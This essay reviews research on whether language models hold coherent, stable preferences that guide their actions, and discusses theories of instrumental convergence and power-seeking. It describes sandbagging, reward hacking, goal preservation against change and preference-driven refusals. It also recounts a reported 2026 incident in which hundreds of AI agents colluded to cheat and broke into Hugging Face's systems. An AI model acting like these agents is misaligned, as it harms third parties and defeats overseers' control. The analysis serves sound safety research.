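In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select only the pairs whose answers would be most informative.

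They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a gift of $10 has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of .5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1) = .84.

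The fitted utilities predicted answers the researchers had left out of the fitting, with greater accuracy for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes produced a cycle of preferences. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues next tested whether the models valued gambles as expected utility theory requires. They estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. In one such case, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the weighted average across the possible candidates.

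Another test used 20 scenarios in which a starting situation made a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to the endings they made likely. The pattern largely disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion.

Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models use their utilities to guide decisions. However, the models were still being asked for a preference, so the result is better evidence of stability across question formats than of influence. Overall, the study provides strong evidence of fit, some evidence of stability and little evidence of influence.

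### What a good fit shows

Any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can depend on whole histories, as the twitching robot showed. *Utility Engineering* uses more restricted functions, which give each outcome the same distribution of utilities whatever the alternative is. They would fit a model badly if it chose at random or in cycles, so a good fit shows that a single scale summarises the model's answers to this kind of question. It also suggests that predicting text need not produce the cycles in Goldstein's examples.

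A utility scale can fit a model's answers well without showing whose preferences it describes. Mazeika and colleagues also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at .13. A model can evidently produce different preferences for different characters, so its usual preferences may belong to the Assistant character. They may also reflect what the model has learned about people's values. A sociologist who filled in the questionnaire as an average voter would give consistent answers without sharing the voter's preferences.

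### Reported beliefs and actual decisions

Maximising expected utility requires beliefs as well as preferences, and the beliefs a model reports may not be the ones behind its decisions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (ICLR 2026) tests for this mismatch in medical diagnosis. It gives conditions under which no rational agent could truly hold the probabilities that a model reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two such conditions in detail.

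They asked models for the probability that a patient had some illness. In a separate context, they gave the same evidence and asked for a decision: diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The reported probability cannot be the one the model acts on if either of these conditions fails:

- **The decision adds no information.** Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 as ill and 50 as well. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second really are ill, the decisions drew on information that the reported 30% left out.
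- **Decisions follow the probability.** As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards the decisions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

The test does not assume that the model wants any particular result, and it allows for noisy choices. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with the reported beliefs would behave the same way. But Yamin and colleagues had to exclude utility functions that depend directly on the patient's evidence, because such a function could justify any pattern of decisions.

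The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and crying and fever in children. In all 16 combinations of model and illness, the model's decisions added information about who was ill beyond the probabilities it reported. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill, giving it the decision as well as the reported probability reduced its error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others. Decisions clearly followed the reported probability in 9 combinations, and in another 6 the results were compatible with a weaker version of the condition. Llama's decisions about fever violated the weaker version too.

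The stronger models' reported probabilities explain most, but not all, of their decisions, so the two fit only approximately. The researchers asked for every decision, so these results do not test whether models' preferences guide what they do when no one asks them to decide. Even a complete fit would not have proved that the models were honest, since a model could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report.

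*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found closer agreement between what models reported and what they chose when they decided whether to take on contracts that they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported, and the utility functions that best fit those decisions all increased with wealth. This is further evidence that a utility function can describe models' choices.

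### Changes of wording and setting

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for an answer in words instead of a number. Every model changed some of its answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so a trivial change of format could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

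Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent. This objection matters most for that paper's most alarming results, such as the finding that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that values all lives equally cannot express indifference if it has to answer "A" or "B", so the method treats a slight bias toward one answer as a difference in utility.

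A slight tilt can also produce a dramatic exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues gave N lives in a country the utility

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b depend on the country. Suppose two countries have the same a, .2, and their values of b differ by .46. The exchange rate is then e^(.46/.2), or about ten lives to one. But if the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would save one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 68% of the time. The actual values for GPT-4o may be different, but an exchange rate alone does not show how strong a preference is.

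Mazeika and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism in their appendices. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

When a model's choice still depends on the order of the options, one interpretation is that the model is expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Across many models, averaging the answers from both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new answers.

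This is a good reply to the charge that option order makes the answers meaningless, but it does not answer the objection about indifference, because none of these variations lets the model decline to choose. It may strengthen that objection, since it implies that models are sometimes indifferent when the format forces them to pick. The model may also have one of Thornley's preferential gaps between $3,000 and a car, rather than being indifferent, and raising the sum to $3,001 would help to show which.

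Preferences between very different outcomes, such as a kayak and a large fall in poverty, are probably more stable than preferences between the lives of people from two countries. Averaging over both orders also hides some instability of the kind Wasson and colleagues found by analysing the two orders separately.

Purpose and context also affect models' preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, which is reasonable, since people buy treats for different reasons from everyday goods. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account also raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, which is harder to justify if the card is worth the same amount. This result is evidence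 against stable preferences, but people show similar effects.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict how the models would play the last round of several games. There were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning could not explain a mismatch. The predictions were wrong, most consistently about the model's own monetary payoff. This is evidence that models' preferences are not stable between questionnaires and games.

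### Preferences that nobody asks about

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a direct test of whether models' preferences influence what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five frontier models from two companies, which they do not name. They measured the models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

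The study had each model choose between the recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and turned the choices into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess. It also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at .91 to .92 in every model, which supports both fit and stability across these two formats. The models could also sort the recipients alphabetically, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they were not producing the same list regardless of the instruction.

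Slama and colleagues then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations.

| Task | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation of .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of .80 to .91 in all five |
| Refuse to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (correlation of .57 to .83) |
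| Answer reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one less accurate, two unaffected |
| Complete agentic tasks to benefit a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

The donation advice is weaker evidence that preferences influence behavior than its correlations suggest, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The advice is therefore mainly evidence that the preferences are stable. Refusals are better evidence of influence, because nobody asked the models whether they wanted to help. The researchers measured refusals by repeating each request up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer.

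The models' stated reasons for refusing also varied with their preferences. Three of the models said the choice was personal in 51% to 61% of refusals about their least-preferred recipients and in 96% to 99% of refusals about their most-preferred recipients. A user who saw only one refusal could not notice this pattern.

The reading questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt told the model that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between recipients. In the model with the clearest effect, it rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. One model refused more often when the money would go to less-preferred recipients, and another did the opposite.

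For the agentic tasks, the researchers gave the models tools and compared results for their five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients. The models attempted 53 everyday research problems from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, repeating each task five times for each recipient. That gives 400 hacking runs per model in each group, far too few to detect a difference of one percentage point. The study is evidence against a large effect, but it cannot rule out one as small as the effect on reading questions.

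Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences, which could then reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to motivate anything. Slama and colleagues did the study out of concern about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but they did not measure it directly.

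### Better work for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their longer work. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as *Utility Engineering*, and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

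| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with no outcome at all. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence for fit and against influence, at least for these tasks and these models, which did not include the strongest available.

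Models did worse work when success would fund something harmful that they had probably been trained to avoid, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A task's consequences can therefore affect how well a model does it, but the utilities fitted to the model's choices don't seem to predict when they will.

Steady effort is also compatible with having preferences. A conscientious translator works equally well whichever charity receives the fee, even if she cares a great deal about one of them. Her preferences would show more clearly in decisions the job leaves to her. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated an uncertain quantity, a task that leaves more to their judgment than a reading question whose answer is in the passage. They had read that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The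 paper reports that the models' own values shaped their answers, which supports the view that preferences influence what models do.

### Paying to avoid harm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested whether agents would give something up for what they seemed to value. Nine models each controlled two tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the software stopped the tractor and gave the model three options: drive over the animal, using no extra fuel; swerve, usually using 2 units; or leave the pasture, using considerably more. A fresh copy of the model made each decision, with no record of earlier ones.

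The rocks tested whether the models understood the controls, because hitting one took away 10 units of fuel. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so misunderstanding the controls does not explain why the animals died.

The researchers used two briefings. One said the team's score would depend on its crops, cooperation and morality, without defining morality. The other, neutral briefing left morality out. The table shows the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

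| Model | Morality in the briefing | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17.8% of the animals under the moral briefing, but a fault with its reasoning setting means this rate can't be reliably compared with its rate under the neutral briefing. When reasoning was turned off for Haiku, its rate under the moral briefing rose from 4.5% to 94.3%.

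Under the neutral briefing, almost no animal was worth 2 units of fuel to any of these models. This is strong evidence that concern for animals did not influence their choices in this setting, and the gap between the briefings is strong evidence that any such concern was not stable. When the briefing mentioned morality, the models usually reasoned from the scoring rule and considered what a moral agent would do. They may have been pursuing a goal from the prompt, as a coding agent does when a user asks it to fix a test, without any lasting concern for animals. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that some of them were protecting the farmer's property.

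Under the moral briefing, four of the six models tested responded clearly to the amount of fuel needed to swerve. Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. Terra became somewhat less careful as the amount rose but still spared about 95%. This gives modest support to fit, since a consistent trade-off between animals and fuel would produce this pattern. However, no tractor ran out of fuel, and Terra brought in the best harvest while killing only three animals, so the models were responding more to a number in the prompt than to a real sacrifice.

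Small changes to the briefing could outweigh these price effects. The standard version included four bullet points on how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed these bullet points, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3% and Gemini's from 39% to about 4%. Replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length gave the same low rates, so prompt length was not the cause. With the driving instructions present, Gemini tended to reason like an operator following the machine's rules.

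The moral briefing had no significant effect on how models treated the neighbour's corn in the same game. Under both briefings, all the models took some of this corn, which was often closer. The software stopped the tractor to offer a choice about each animal, but it listed the neighbour's corn as another destination, and nothing prompted the models to consider whether taking it was wrong.

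## What can be inferred about future AI behaviour

A forecaster can assume only that an AI system is rational, meaning that its beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together. On the simulated farm built by Brazilek and colleagues, two of the models spared far more animals after the researchers deleted four lines about driving from the briefing, and knowing how coherent the models' preferences were would not have helped predict this. If the forecaster also assumes what the system wants, they can work out which actions would serve that goal. A forecast can also draw on how developers trained the system and what it and similar systems have done so far.

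Rationality alone supports only conditional predictions about an agent's behaviour. Means-end rationality, for example, allows a coding agent either to make an edit needed to pass the tests or to give up on passing them. A perfectly coherent agent might have the goal of making the tests pass, the goal of making them fail or, like the Predictor that LawZero is trying to build, no goals.

### Means that serve many ends

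The best-known attempt to predict more than this is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Omohundro proposed an early version, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the standard one. Bostrom lists five such means: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Later writers added gaining power. The argument for survival is that an agent that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal, whether that is making paperclips, curing diseases or writing poems.

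Bostrom combines two claims about intelligent agents. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. If both claims are true, people could predict some of what a superintelligent machine would do without knowing its final goal.

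The argument still assumes that the agent has final goals. A hypothetical reasoner that only forms beliefs would have no use for resources, because it would have no goals for them to serve. The content of the goal matters too. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to stop to gather resources or develop technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

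Bostrom also moves from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow both treat these as separate claims. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few people try to become billionaires. The attempt takes years and usually fails. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An agent that wants a large pile of paperclips is more likely to get one with money than without it, but getting money first may not make success any more likely than starting to bend wire at once.

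### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests the thesis on an imagined superintelligence called Sia. A function gives each possible way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Since the orthogonality thesis leaves those desires unknown, Gallow draws them at random, under three conditions:

- Every possible world has the same average value.
- Values above and below that average are equally likely.
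- The value of one world carries no information about the value of another.

Gallow then sets Sia a decision and works out which option its desires are likely to favour.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is always 50% likely to choose each one, even if one act is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone. Sia may care about the acts themselves as well as their results. For example, if it wants to calculate the digits of π, it may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to conquer anyone. The twitching robot's utility function also covered its own actions.

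When an agent faces a sequence of choices, it can be more likely to pick the option that leaves more choices open. Suppose an agent called Sia can take a train ticket to Rome or a rail pass, which will let it choose tomorrow between Rome, Paris and Vienna. If Sia is equally likely to prefer Rome by ticket, Rome by pass, Paris or Vienna, it takes the pass with probability 3/4, because three of the four results require the pass. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With 100 prizes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 99% chance that it turns down the first and waits.

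Sia is therefore biased towards acts that allow more choices later. By the same reasoning, it is biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. It will change its desires only if "change and get A" is the best of the three possible results. If all three are equally likely to be best, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

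Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many different worlds has an expected value close to the average, because good and bad possibilities cancel out, so it is less often the best or worst option. In one example, three acts, ordered from least to most left to chance, have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

None of these biases amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Playing can lead to more later choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to end the game safely. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but at best weakly supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity.

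Gallow's third condition is open to challenge, because real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. A traveller who loves Rome will probably like it about equally whether she arrives with a ticket or a pass. Critics also object to comparing acts two at a time. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans and nine of them begin with acquiring a tool. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins with acquiring the tool. The bias towards more choices that Gallow describes already captures some of this effect.

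In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow accepts that the probability distribution over desires is the natural thing to object to, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The question is fair but hard to answer without looking at how real systems get their goals.

### Tarsney's ranking of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He also studies an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function, but his function assigns utilities only to final outcomes. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the function equally likely, that no utilities are ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

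On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows and at least one more. The rail pass gives more power than the ticket in this sense, because its holder can go to Rome or elsewhere. If the agent likes Rome best, which happens a third of the time, it is indifferent between the two and picks at random. Otherwise it takes the pass. Its probability of choosing the pass is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Gallow's figure of 3/4 is lower because Sia may prefer to reach Rome by ticket.

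A stronger form of power makes the choice almost certain. Suppose the ticket goes to one of the three cities at random. With the pass, the agent can shift probability from any city it likes less to any city it likes more, so every agent with a preference between the cities takes the pass. Money and computing power might work like the pass if they help with every goal.

Tarsney argues that survival and information fit his account. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a fixed set of probabilities over outcomes, which a surviving agent could roughly match by doing nothing. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still do whatever it would have done otherwise.

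However, real choices usually involve trade-offs, and how much an agent will risk for power depends on how much it likes what it can already get. Suppose the office that issues the pass may be shut, in which case an agent that tries for the pass will be stuck at home. Let home have a utility of 0 and the agent's favourite city a utility of 1. If Rome, which the agent can reach without the pass, has a utility of 0.6, the agent will try for the pass as long as the chance of finding the office shut is below 40%. If Rome has a utility of 0.9, that chance must be below 10%, and if Rome is its favourite city, the agent will accept no risk.

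Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. An example with four cities shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out one city, and a fair draw picks one of the other three. In the second, it can give one city a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An easy-to-please agent, which gives three cities a utility of 1 and one city 0, prefers the first position because it can rule out the city it doesn't want. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one city a utility of 1 and the others 0, prefers the second because its chance of getting that city is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

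| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one city | Expected utility of favouring one city |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | .83 |
| Hard to please | .33 | .50 |

A forecaster who does not know which kind of agent is more common cannot say which position a random agent would choose.

The thesis is more informative about an agent that could gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would be inclined to seek such power unless they expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting the behaviour of future AI agents if they instead live among many rivals of similar strength, as people do.

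An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. One agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when they want different things and refuse to defer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that states compete for power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

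Tarsney assumes that AI systems maximise expected utility and that their goals are random. He doubts the coherence argument that writers often use to justify the first assumption, and he does not claim that real systems will meet the second. His theorems show what follows if both assumptions hold, and a forecaster needs other evidence that they do.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Gallow and Bostrom agree that many agents would have reason to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to do so. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

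Suppose that an agent wants to make paperclips on Monday, so it buys wire that day, but by Tuesday it no longer wants paperclips. Núñez's formulation of the norm of means-end coherence concerns what an agent intends and believes at a single time. The agent would have violated the norm if it had refused to buy wire on Monday while wanting paperclips. Since it bought the wire and had dropped the goal by Tuesday, it meets the norm on both days.

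A defender can reply that some changes of goal require the agent to decide beforehand. For example, someone might offer to rewrite an agent's goal overnight. When it decides, the agent still wants paperclips and expects the change to mean fewer of them, so accepting seems to work against its goal. Gallow's Sia judges the offer by its present desires and usually refuses.

This reply works while the agent still has the goal, but it does not require the agent to keep the goal. On the wide-scope reading of the means-end norm, an agent that stops wanting paperclips as it accepts the offer is coherent. Means-end rationality may therefore give an agent a reason to resist a planned change to its goals without making those goals stable.

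One could also reply that agents that keep abandoning their goals would achieve little, so developers would not build or keep them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about selection and training. Current models differ in their tendency to abandon goals, as Menon and colleagues found when they changed models' instructions halfway through a run.

### A poor record of prediction?

Arepo (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the instrumental convergence thesis is a poor guide to what AI systems do. Arepo counts it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and says such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also argues that writers have defined the thesis so loosely that it may not predict anything definite, and would replace it with a framework based more on observation.

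Much of the informal discussion is vague, but Gallow and Tarsney both give exact definitions. The resulting claims cover fewer situations and give less reason to expect a disaster than the informal ones do.

Critics can also point to cases where models misbehaved less even as they became better at achieving goals. Defenders answer that developers may be reducing bad tendencies faster than growing ability brings them out. Both explanations fit the record, so it gives little support to either. A forecaster could make the thesis easier to test by specifying in advance a goal, a means of achieving it and a downside the agent will accept. For example, they might predict that an agent rewarded for passing tests will seek wider access to a computer whenever this raises its chance of passing, even if the user has told it not to.

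### Goals that come from training

Reinforcement learning on long tasks can produce goal pursuit in a system that is far from fully rational. It strengthens habits that lead to results, such as checking work and trying again after an error, but does not remove incoherence that has no effect on reward.

Training also partly answers Gallow's question about which distribution of desires to use. Developers reward particular results rather than drawing goals at random, and the model learns some goal or habit that leads to those results in training. The learned goal may still differ from the intended one. A model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write good programs, to satisfy the tests by any means, or to do whatever a grader seems to want. Which of these it learns matters more for predicting its behaviour than a theorem about random agents does.

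A model may even seek power when doing so serves none of its goals. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that both reinforcement learning and the characters that models learn to play can produce this tendency. For instance, if wider permissions helped in many training tasks, a model might keep seeking them where they are useless. GPT-OSS-20B similarly kept collecting keys after Arghal and colleagues had removed the door.

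A rational power-seeker waits to act until a plan has a reasonable chance of success, while the misguided kind Taylor describes might carry out a dangerous step, such as a difficult hack, as part of a plan that could never work. Taylor expects the risk from misguided power-seekers to arrive earlier, because current models can be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan.

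### Wrong goals and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so a score of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a score near 1 means its failures are almost entirely inconsistent.

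If one software test is recorded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an agent that fails every time has a bias² of 1 and no variance, so it scores 0. An agent that fails in one run out of ten has an average result of .9. Its bias² is .1² = .01 and its variance is .9 × .1 = .09, so it scores .09 / (.01 + .09) = .9.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared the longer half of runs on the same problem with the shorter half. Success rates were similar, but errors in the longer half were considerably more inconsistent.

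As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

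The researchers also trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (inconsistent error), which suggests that a system can acquire a goal well before it can pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence for inconsistency on long tasks is good, but inconsistency is weaker evidence that an agent has no bad goal. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals 1 minus the failure rate. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in ten would score 0.9, the same as one that failed one run in ten by accident. Error-incoherence measures how repeatable a failure is, not whether it served a purpose. This does not undermine the comparison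 of longer and shorter runs, since their success rates were similar.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Nearly all the tasks had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the models' training had rewarded a seriously mistaken goal for them. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could dominate as models improve, and they recommend more research on this. The commercial models they tested are also several generations old.

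### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no person had told them to. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes the findings of an independent investigation she took part in. About 1,200 agents had formed teams to cheat on their tasks, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

| Ground for prediction | What it would have suggested | What it would have left open |
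|---|---|---|
| Rationality alone | An agent that intends to break in takes the steps it believes necessary, or gives up | Whether any agent would intend to break in |
| Rationality plus the goal of a high score | Interest in anything that raises the score, including access, resources and allies | Whether the agents wanted a high score or an honest solution, and what they would risk for it |
| Training and track record | More rule-breaking from agents that had already broken rules | How many agents would take part and what they would attack |

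*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents had begun to escape their limits inside OpenAI in May. Anyone who knew this had a specific reason to expect trouble in July. But past behaviour was a poor guide to the scale of that trouble, even for a specialist like Cotra, who had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had created several helpers.

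Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the events "exactly what has been predicted". Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack. The incident partly fits that thesis, since Yudkowsky and colleagues report that the agents tried to acquire resources and internet access. They also report that some agents sacrificed themselves, which fits less well with survival as a convergent goal. A defender can reasonably answer that an agent may serve its goal by sacrificing itself if others will carry on. But a thesis that can explain both self-preservation and self-sacrifice can't predict either without details about the agents' goals.

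The incident is also a reason not to read the Hot Mess study as evidence that AI systems will rarely pursue unintended aims together, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same unintended aim. However, the agents were in contact, so their agreement does not show that each would have chosen that aim alone. Cheating for a better result also resembles the problem of misplaced rewards that the Hot Mess study singled out.

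### Differences between models

Models can behave very differently under the same instructions. In Brazilek and colleagues' farm test, when the briefing mentioned morality, the rate at which models drove over animals ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%, and OpenAI made the models at both extremes.

Rationality alone gives no reason to expect a difference of this size. An agent can coherently spare an animal because it wants a high morality score, or drive over it because it wants only to save fuel. It can also coherently cheat because it wants only a high score, or work honestly because it wants to do what the user asked. Differences in training and ability are a more likely explanation, though it is impossible to tell from the rates which differences matter. Questionnaires about preferences might not have helped either, since Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences had no significant effect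 on agentic tasks.

A model that rarely cheats in tests may behave worse elsewhere, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. A single test also does not show whether a model that cheats has a lasting aim or is only using cheating to reach the goal in its prompt. To predict how often the next model will cheat, a forecaster would need to know what its developers changed in training and then test the new model.
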